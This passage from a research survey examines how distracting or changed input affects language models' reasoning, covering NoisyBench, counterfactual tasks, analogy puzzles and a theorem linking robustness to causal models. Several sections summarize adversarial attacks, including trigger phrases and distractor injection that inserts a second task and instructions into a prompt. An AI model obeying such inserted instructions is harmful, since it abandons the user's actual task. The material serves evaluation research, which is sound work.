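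| Distilled model | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

A model's responses to the same problem vary in length even without the triggers, so the triggers probably account for only part of the increase in length. Longer responses are slower and more expensive for users, but they are not evidence of poor reasoning, since a model may use some of the extra text to check whether the added sentence matters.

Two of R1's responses show how different the resulting errors can be. In a geometry problem, the hint about 175 made the response seven times as long. R1 misapplied a theorem, reached a contradiction and then chose 175 because the problem had suggested it. The correct answer was 61. The hint did not obviously cause the mistake with the theorem, but it gave R1 an answer to use once its own reasoning had failed.

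Given a calculus problem with the advice about saving money added, R1 wrote twice as much as it had without the advice and overlooked a condition it had previously applied correctly. This error has no visible connection to saving money, and R1 might also have made it on another run of the original problem.

### Random and misleading documents

*Lost in the Noise* added much more text. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, which cover finding information in documents, reasoning, the use of software tools, and social bias and other alignment problems. The researchers tested seven reasoning models on the original questions and with three kinds of distractor:

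- **Random documents** on unrelated subjects.
- **Random chats** between other users and a chatbot.
- **Misleading text** that resembles the question but does not help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of this, although the document tasks used misleading passages from the original datasets.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study. AIME is a mathematics competition, MuSiQue requires a model to combine facts from several documents, and BBEH-Mini is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. In the retail task, the model acts as a customer service agent.

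| Test | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Retail agent | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores. Gemini's ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0 with misleading text. The choice of average matters even more for the paper's headline result, a drop of about 80% for an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. That model's harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, largely because its retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

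The drop on MuSiQue resembles the effect of planted sentences on SQuAD models. The task is to find evidence in documents, so a model must tell the correct passages from the misleading ones. An AIME problem contains everything a model needs, and Gemini lost only 4.5 points there with misleading text, or little more than one of the competition's 30 problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b lost three points. Both models still solved most of the problems, which would be hard to explain if they could not reason.

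Some models did much worse on AIME, however. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 with misleading text, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.7 to 59.3. Both could solve most of the problems without the added text, so they had the necessary mathematics, but their ability to use it depended heavily on the input being free of such text.

A language model, not a person, checked that the misleading text left the correct answer unchanged, so some of the questions may have become ambiguous. Each question also comes with up to 100 random documents, and long inputs can cause errors by themselves. This is one reason to compare distractors with neutral text of the same length.

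### Attention and longer reasoning

*Lost in the Noise* sorted distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question to see what makes a distractor harmful. Models were less accurate and reasoned for longer when the similarity was higher. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the extra steps went to text that looked useful.

The researchers also conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse when distractors are present. The correlation between longer reasoning and more errors does not establish this on its own, because difficult questions lead to both. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning on the same question.

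They then examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant statistics added. In one, the user has a cat and a dog, and the added text gives a probability that they have certain weights. The model's attention to the added text was much higher when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This fits with the added text distracting the model, but it is a correlation in one small model. The model may also return to the added text because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

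*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) offers more specific evidence from factual questions. It identifies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, through which irrelevant text lowers the model's score for the correct answer. Text about physics, another country and a different fact about the same country all had this effect. The effect was larger when the researchers chose the most harmful text for each question than when they chose text at random. These results fit the distraction explanation well, since the added text suppresses an answer the model would otherwise favour. But recalling a fact requires much less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so the same mechanism may not explain CatAttack.

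### Training models to find useful information

*Lost in the Noise* also tested whether models can learn to cope with distractors. The researchers trained three models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one version, a model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the other, it could also earn one for copying or paraphrasing the useful information before answering. The table gives the harmonic mean over all 11 datasets with misleading text.

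| Model | No extra training | Reward for answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The additional reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the ordinary reward. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 38.1 with the ordinary reward to 55.5 with both rewards, but the 55.5 seems to be an error because the harmonic mean of the 11 scores the paper lists is 44.7.

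Training by imitation was less successful. Qwen3-4B's average fell to 16.7 after it learned from examples with correct answers and references. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of earlier abilities.

The gains from reinforcement learning suggest that the smaller models' architecture allowed them to select information well, but they had not learned to do so. However, the training may also have made them better at the tasks in general. Training with the ordinary reward raised Qwen3-4B's AIME score in the presence of misleading text from 14.4 to 27.2, and some of that gain could be due to better mathematics.

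### Irrelevant rules in a chain of logic

On a simpler task, some models can ignore a lot of irrelevant text. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a four-step chain of rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on). The models had to determine whether the last item in the chain was true, given that the first was true. The researchers gave the items meaningless names and added up to 128 rules about other items.

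They ran 20 trials at each level and excluded those in which a model ran out of space, since a limit on computation is an auxiliary factor. Nine of the models never fell below 95%. At least six, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, were right in every counted trial with 128 irrelevant rules. Three others fell to 80%, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84%, and a score of 80% with anything from 58% to 92%.

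A more serious weakness of the test is that the correct answer is always "True", so a model could get a perfect score by answering "True" without reading the rules. Islam and colleagues did not include broken chains, which would have exposed this, but in another part of their study they added a statement that contradicted a step in the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven models without special training in reasoning scored about zero, usually because they still answered "True". Their high scores with irrelevant rules are therefore weak evidence that they followed the chain.

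The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing. It gave the expected answer to 72.5% of the problems with contradictions, so it was not answering "True" every time. None of the models was reliable on these problems, but the prompt gave no instructions for handling contradictions. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer.

These results are compatible with the large drops on NoisyBench. The irrelevant rules share no names with the chain, so a model can find the relevant ones by matching names. Misleading text is harder to ignore because it resembles the question, and a model has to understand more of it to see that it does not help.

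### Inserted tasks and distracting images

Some larger drops in accuracy occur when the added text includes instructions to do another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted a second task into the prompt, such as a mathematics or coding problem, and instructed the model to work on it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the original task collapsed on several benchmarks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell far less. Simple arithmetic often reduced accuracy as much as competition problems did.

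A model that follows the inserted instructions is working on the wrong task, but it may still reason well about that task. The attack is mainly evidence about which instructions a model follows. Zhang and colleagues found that training on examples of such attacks restored much of the lost accuracy in some models.

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models more directly with the models they came from. They added true but irrelevant information to 506 images that accompany questions, many of them about mathematics. People checked every image to make sure the correct answer had not changed.

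GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a difference of about 18 questions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and there seem to be no comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026.

The study also included six reasoning models that share an architecture with an ordinary model. All six lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0, although the two were almost equally accurate on the original images. The five reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the original model. Blur and other visual damage did not produce such a consistent difference.

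Sun and colleagues found that models often mentioned the added information in their wrong answers and used it as evidence. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunities to use an irrelevant detail. If so, training a model to reason step by step can also make it easier to distract, which makes distractibility a poor measure of whether it can reason.

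## Familiar tasks with changed rules as tests of counterfactual competence

Adding a fact about cats to a mathematics problem doesn't change the answer, so it can only test whether a model ignores irrelevant information. Other researchers change the rules of the problem, for example by setting an addition problem in base 9 instead of base 10. This changes the correct answer, and a model that understands addition should give the new one. Such tests are meant to measure the ability itself rather than to find text that makes a model fail.

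### Keeping the procedure and changing an assumption

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a set of background assumptions $w$, which they call a world:

$$y=f_w(x)$$

Ordinary addition assumes that numbers are in base 10. Most tests keep such assumptions fixed and try new inputs. Wu and colleagues changed the assumptions but kept the procedure. In base 10, 25 + 36 is 61. In base 9, the same digits add up to 62, because 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Both sums require adding column by column and carrying. A model that has learned this procedure should manage both versions, while a model that mostly relies on sums memorized from its training data should do well only in base 10.

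A model might also fail because it does not understand what "base 9" means. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same assumption. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30. If a model passes this check but gets the sums wrong, it is less likely that it failed because it misunderstood the instruction.

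They built 11 pairs of familiar and changed tasks, including these:

- **Programming:** run or write code in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.
- **Logic:** decide whether a conclusion follows from premises that contradict common sense.
- **Chess:** judge whether an opening is legal when the knights and bishops have swapped places.
- **Drawing:** write code that draws an object upside down or on its side.

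GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than guessing on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. In some addition tests, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks. For instance, it would draw a line at the correct edge of an upside-down picture, but then draw the house the right way up.

Familiarity explains part of the pattern. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but left a large one in bases 9, 11 and 16. But the models that did best on a familiar task also tended to do best on its changed version, which suggests that some of what they had learned applied to both. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting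 can coexist in the same model.

A lower score does not always mean that a model was reciting, because the changed task may be harder. Base 11, for example, has one more digit than base 10. A musician who has to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Other changes may be too easy to undo. If the premises about dogs in a logic problem now concern headphones, a model could replace the headphones with dogs and recall the original answer.

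Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they did not test any people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, point out that people, like models, reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference. A model that does worse with strange premises may therefore have a weakness that people share.

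These results describe models from early 2023. GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, makes almost no mistakes on similarly designed letter puzzles, but researchers argued for a long time before working out what those puzzles measure.

### The permuted alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies it had not been trained on. Some of these used strings of letters. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter problem, and the researchers concluded that the model had developed an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

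The ordinary alphabet appears very often in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on memory. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet and by using steps of two letters instead of one. In their alphabet, xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse, changing bfzt to bfzn moves the last letter forward one step, so pdic should become pdis. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all of the new problems.

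Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols. They gave the problems to three GPT models and about 260 people. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. The gap was smaller on harder problems, where people also did badly. When a problem combined three further complications, such as a reversed order or extra letters, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

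Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting besides analogy, because a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models count badly. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model used code to find the positions and solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as the people they tested and clearly better than GPT-4 without code. Scores were nearly the same on a newly shuffled alphabet, so the model had not simply memorised published problems.

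However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The version without code was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from this written reasoning, and the experiment cannot show how much.

Lewis and Mitchell also rejected the claim that the task requires counting. To find the letter after c, one can look for c in the printed alphabet and read the next letter, without knowing that c is the 24th. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly in their shuffled and symbol alphabets, and nearly always named the previous one correctly.

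Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, found the same mismatch in a later model. They gave short puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four language models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Group or model | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
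| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children were no better than most of the models on the familiar alphabet, but their scores did not drop when it changed. Claude 3.5 could name the letters before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, so it had the information it needed for the puzzles and still did worse on them.

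This makes counting a less convincing explanation, but the models may still have failed because they could do each part of the task but not all of them at once. Finding one neighbouring letter takes a single step, while an analogy requires the model to find the rule, locate a new letter and apply the rule to it. Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, which left the models no room to write down intermediate steps.

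To find out why these models failed, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of locating letters while keeping the analogy the same. They could, for example, print each letter's position beside it and, in a separate test, let the model reason in writing without running code. If accuracy recovered only when the positions were supplied, Webb and colleagues would be right. If a model could locate every letter and reason in writing but still chose the wrong rule, that would favour Lewis and Mitchell. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

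The evidence is much clearer on whether language models can solve the puzzles at all. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 1,200 problems each in the shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had used. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning effort.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
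|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People had scored 51.5% on the problems with steps of two. GPT-5.4's results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can solve analogies only in a familiar alphabet. The main reservation is that the study used only one alphabet, which had been public since 2023, so the models may have been trained on the problems. Long and colleagues also do not say whether the models could run code.

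Some of the low scores may be due more to how answers were marked than to the models' ability. In one type of problem, the model has to correct a wrong letter in a string. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% on this type and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. The version of GPT-4 with code had scored zero out of ten on it, but Webb and colleagues found that all ten answers followed a different rule that also fits the example. If bfghi changes to efghi, the rule could be to repair the sequence or to replace the first letter with e, but only answers that follow the first rule earn a point. Long and colleagues marked answers by exact match, so the weaker models they tested may have lost points in the same way.

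### Right answers from nearby words

A model can also give the right answer to a changed question for the wrong reason. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022) examined this with counterfactual conditionals, which describe what would happen if something false were true. One item begins "If cats had liked vegetables, they would be cheaper to keep" and goes on to what families would feed their cats. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "carrots", which fits the imagined world, and "fish", which fits the real one.

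On a large set of computer-generated items, GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the word that fits the imagined world 71.3% of the time, but only 14.7% of the time when given the final sentence alone. The model seemed able to override real-world facts about cats. But the word "vegetables" might make "carrots" more likely whatever the sentence means.

To check this, Li and colleagues kept the opening about vegetables and started the next sentence with "In reality". This makes "fish" the correct word, although "vegetables" is still nearby. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model preferred the "carrots" type of answer.

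| Model | Imagined world ("carrots" is correct) | "In reality" ("fish" is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 28.0 |

A model that understood both sentences would score high in the first column and low in the second, and only GPT-3 came close. The other models mostly gave the same answer either way, so their successes in the first column probably depended more on nearby words than on the imagined situation. The evidence for GPT-3's advantage was weaker on a smaller set of items from psychology experiments, where its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

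A third test referred only to "the pet", so models could not rely on knowing what cats eat. "If the pet had loved vegetables" implies that it does not love them, whereas "Because the pet loved vegetables" implies that it does. Asked what people in fact feed the pet, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of the generated items after "if" and in 32.2% after "because". The difference is in the right direction, but a reader who understood the sentences would answer "fish" nearly always after "if" and rarely after "because". For each of the other four models, the two rates differed by nine percentage points or less.

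All five models are now obsolete, but the experiment shows that success can be as ambiguous as failure. From the first column alone, one might conclude that MPNet was reasoning about an imagined world. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-3, which did better, may have learned from its enormous training data that wording such as "if" and "had" changes which words tend to follow, without working out what the imagined situation involves.

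### Nested clauses and time to reason

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) makes familiar associations useless in a different way. It pairs sentences that have clauses inside other clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with sentences that have the same grammar but describe unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter who delivers the mail. Readers can tell who did what in both kinds by following the grammar, but they will get the second kind wrong if they guess from what dogs and waiters usually do.

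The sentences have one to six nested clauses. Easy questions ask who did what, medium ones ask how many people or things were involved or what action happened further along the chain, and hard ones ask about causes and consequences. Without extended reasoning, the three models tested did about equally well on likely and unlikely events in sentences with one or two clauses. The average gap between likely and unlikely events widened to more than nine points at six clauses, so the models seem to have relied more on association as the grammar became harder to follow.

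The table shows the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in per cent, on sentences with six nested clauses.

| Questions | Events | Direct answer | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | likely | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Easy | unlikely | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium | likely | 55.7 | 84.1 |
| Medium | unlikely | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard | likely | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard | unlikely | 15.6 | 60.8 |

Claude got 18.0% of the questions about these sentences right, but 58.8% of the same questions when it had room to reason. The lower score therefore partly reflected a limit on computation, which is an auxiliary factor, and does not by itself show that Claude could not follow the causal chain. The easy questions are even more informative, because extended reasoning cut the gap between likely and unlikely events from 38 points to less than 3, which means that Claude could follow the grammar when association did not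 help.

Extended reasoning did not always help. On medium questions about unlikely events in the simplest sentences, it lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5%. In some of its written reasoning, Claude counted the people or things in a sentence correctly and then abandoned the correct answer. The other two models, from Google and DeepSeek, gained more from reasoning on likely events than on unlikely ones, so the narrowing of Claude's gap between the two may not be typical.

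The hard questions are also a doubtful measure of grammar. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered only 44.5% of them correctly even for easy sentences, which had a single nested clause and described a likely event. But the expected answer to a question about the consequence of the dog's involvement can be "none", and a model that describes the dog's bark instead gets no credit. The human results are little help as a comparison because only three volunteers saw each sentence, and their accuracy on likely events rose from 39% with three nested clauses to 72% with four.

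### The same order in different words

A model's answer may also depend on wording when it should depend only on the facts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests this with people standing in a line. The model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours, and must say whether one named person is in front of another. The researchers then describe the same line differently by rewording some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling them. They vary the length of the line from 4 to 1,024 people.

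Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a model cannot succeed by always giving the same one. Each pair of descriptions has three possible outcomes. Let $R$ be the share of pairs on which the model is right both times, $D$ the share on which it is wrong both times and $U$ the share on which it is right only once. Then

$$R+D+U=1,\qquad \text{mean accuracy}=R+\frac{U}{2}$$

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1's mean accuracy was 73.1%, but $R$ was only 56.8%. $U$ was 32.7%, so its answer depended on the wording for almost a third of the lines. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind" throughout, its accuracy on the original descriptions, averaged over all lengths, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time.

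The researchers also invented new words for the relations, which makes this partly a test of changed rules. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored about 87% with invented comparative words. With invented words for directions, its accuracy on the reworded descriptions was 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained how each word related to its opposite.

Reasoning again made a large difference. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in per cent at four settings for reasoning effort.

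| Effort | Original, up to 1,024 people | Reworded, up to 1,024 | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

Jiang and Zhai conclude that even strong models do not meet their condition for competence, which requires correct answers to every version of every problem in the family. This is much stricter than defining competence as a capacity under ideal conditions. A person who read 2,047 shuffled statements would probably make mistakes too, and few would say that this person does not understand "in front of". The researchers also presented the longest lines differently from the others, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

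Success on this test is also open to doubt. The question always compares the first and last people in the line, and the first person is never behind anyone. A model therefore needs only one statement that mentions Amy to determine which end she is at. It can answer correctly for a line of 1,024 people without combining any two statements, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge.

### Following a change in the facts

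Most of these tests state the changed fact or rule, and the model only has to apply it. Counterfactual competence in Judea Pearl's sense requires more. To say whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it, one must first infer something about this patient from what happened (abduction), then imagine the drug withheld, and then predict the result. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested these three steps with computer programs. Larger Qwen2.5 models carried out the calculations better than smaller ones but were no better at planning the steps in the right order. Sums in base 9 would not reveal this weakness, because they involve no abduction.

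Changed rules test sensitivity, which is whether a model changes its answer correctly when relevant content changes, while triggers test invariance, which is whether its answer stays the same when irrelevant content changes. A model that had memorised every sum in base 10 could ignore any number of irrelevant facts about cats but would still get 25 + 36 wrong in base 9. A model that had learned to carry in any base might correctly answer 62, but get the sum wrong when the prompt also mentioned a cat. A test that used only triggers would rank the first model higher, even though only the second model's answers respond to the relevant facts of the problem.

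## A theorem linking robustness to causal models

A successful trigger shows that a model is not robust. Concluding that the model also lacks causal competence requires a link between robustness and causal knowledge. The strongest formal support for such a link is a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which states that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The argument from triggers depends on a different claim, that an agent that fails to adapt has no causal model, and the theorem does not imply it.

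### Causal models, shifts and regret

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a field is wet. It earns one point for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. A valve feeds a sprinkler in the field and is open half the time. The field is wet 80% of the time when the valve is open and, because of rain, 30% of the time when it is closed.

- A **causal model** records which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. Here the valve affects the field, with the probabilities just given.
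- An **intervention** changes a variable from outside. If someone opens the valve, the field will be wet with a probability of 80%. If someone soaks the field with a hose, the valve does not move, so it is still open with a probability of 50%. An observer who merely sees a wet field should put that probability at 73% (0.4/0.55).
- A **distributional shift** is a change in how likely different situations are. The theorem concerns shifts that interventions produce, such as a new farmer who always leaves the valve open.
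- **Regret** is the gap between the agent's expected score and the best expected score possible in the same circumstances. With the valve always open, predicting "wet" earns 0.8 points on average and predicting "dry" earns 0.2, so an agent that predicts "dry" has a regret of 0.6.

### What the theorem states

Let $\sigma$ be a shift, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy under that shift and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy. The theorem applies to an agent whose expected score $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is never more than $\delta$ below the best possible:

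$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\quad\text{for every shift }\sigma$$

Anyone who knows the scoring rule can then use the agent's choices alone to work out an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the score. The model is exact when $\delta$ is zero. For small $\delta$, the errors in its probabilities grow at most in proportion to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may be missing.

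The result depends on several assumptions:

- The shifts include every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no new training. An agent that copes without this knowledge also falls under the theorem, since its task is harder.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score. Classification meets this condition, but most robotics does not.
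- The best policy depends on the state of the environment. If "wet" were always the best prediction, the agent would have nothing to learn.

Some environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly are also exceptions, but a randomly chosen environment has no chance of being one of them.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

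### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an investigator wants to know what probability $p$ the agent's choices imply for a wet field after someone opens the valve. The investigator announces a mixed intervention. With probability $q$ someone will open the valve, and otherwise someone will dry the field completely. The field will then be wet with probability $qp$, so the best prediction is "wet" when $qp$ is above one half and "dry" when it is below. The agent switches at

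$$q_{\text{crit}}=\frac{1}{2p}$$

If it switches at $q=0.625$, then $p$ is 0.8. The investigator repeats the procedure with the valve closed, this time mixing that with soaking the field, and finds a probability of 0.3. Since 0.8 and 0.3 differ, the valve must affect the field.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If it switches at 0.6, the investigator will estimate $p$ as 0.83. The agent loses at most 0.04 points through this mistake, so a small regret allows only a small error in the model.

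With more variables, the method starts with those that affect the score directly and works back to their causes. The recovered model describes information in the agent's policy and need not correspond to a diagram or any other separate component inside the agent.

### From "brittle" to "no causal model"

The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will have high regret under at least one of the shifts. It does not imply the converse, that an agent with high regret under some shift lacks a good causal model. Similarly, anyone who wins a spelling contest knows the alphabet, but someone who loses may also know it.

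Richens and Everitt also proved that, for any such shift, an accurate causal model and a correct description of the shift are enough to calculate a low-regret policy. This doesn't mean that an agent with high regret lacks the model. The agent may have it and still misread its input, misjudge what has changed or make a mistake in the calculation.

### An agent with a corrupted channel

Suppose the agent has the correct causal model of the valve and the field but learns the valve's position from a written report. It predicts "wet" if it reads that the valve is open and "dry" if it reads that it is closed. An attacker then finds a string of words that makes the agent read every report as its opposite. The table gives the results as percentages.

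| Valve | Field is wet | Correct predictions, clean report | Correct predictions, report with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Closed | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 75 | 25 |

The trigger cuts the agent's accuracy from 75% to 25%. The agent would do better to ignore the report and always predict "wet", which would be correct 55% of the time.

On clean input, the same agent answers questions about interventions correctly. Asked how likely the field is to be wet if someone opens the valve, it answers 80%. Asked how likely the valve is to be open if someone soaks the field with a hose, it answers 50%, whereas an agent that knew only which events occur together would answer 73%. This agent is causally competent but not robust, so brittleness does not show that an agent lacks a causal model.

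In the example, it also matters whether the agent knows about the shift. If it knew what the trigger did, it could reverse its reading and return to 75%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A robust agent that learns of the fault stops trusting the gauge and estimates the wind from the station's other measurements.

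A trigger attack usually comes without such a warning. An agent might therefore fail when it meets the trigger and still have low regret under every shift it knew about, which is all the theorem requires. Working out what has changed is a separate problem. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) show how an agent with a causal model can update its beliefs about an unknown shift as it acts, but they point out that different interventions can produce the same observations.

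### Similar gaps in language models

Real language models can also hold causal information that their answers do not reflect. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, had GPT-4o read short stories about chains of causes. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. GPT-4o answered questions about the chains well when the events appeared in causal order, but much worse when they appeared in reverse.

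The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal chain and took the answers from the chain itself. Accuracy was as high for reversed stories as for ordinary ones. When they gave GPT-4o its own chain together with the story, the improvement disappeared. The model could evidently extract the right structure but did not rely on it when it also had the story. However, the stories state each causal link explicitly, so extracting the chain requires careful reading, not discovering causes from data.

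*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. The models' yes-or-no answers were right about 50% of the time, but a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, recovered the correct answer about 97% of the time. A wrong answer alone therefore cannot show that the causal information is missing. The result does not prove that the models reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer, because a probe can pick up information that a model never uses.

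### Is a trigger an intervention?

Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among their examples of shifts that interventions can produce. If the written report is one of the variables in the causal model, adding a fixed string to it is a local intervention by their definition, because the same rule applies whatever the state of the valve and the field. The theorem also covers variables the agent observes, so an agent that is robust to every shift must know how the reports relate to the valve.

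But this intervention changes only the report, not the valve or the field. Even if the agent fails because its causal model has a gap, that gap may be only in how reports relate to the valve. Similarly, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review changes the text but not the reviewer's opinion or the reasons for it. A classifier could accurately model what makes people like a film and still misclassify the altered text.

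The theorem is also technically difficult to apply to triggers, because it gives each variable a fixed, finite set of possible values. If the only possible reports are "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed", a report with a trigger is not among them. One could extend the set to all texts up to a certain length, but the agent would then have to cope with every rule for replacing one text with another, which people probably couldn't do either.

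### Later versions of the theorem

Other researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves and transforms objects in a factory.

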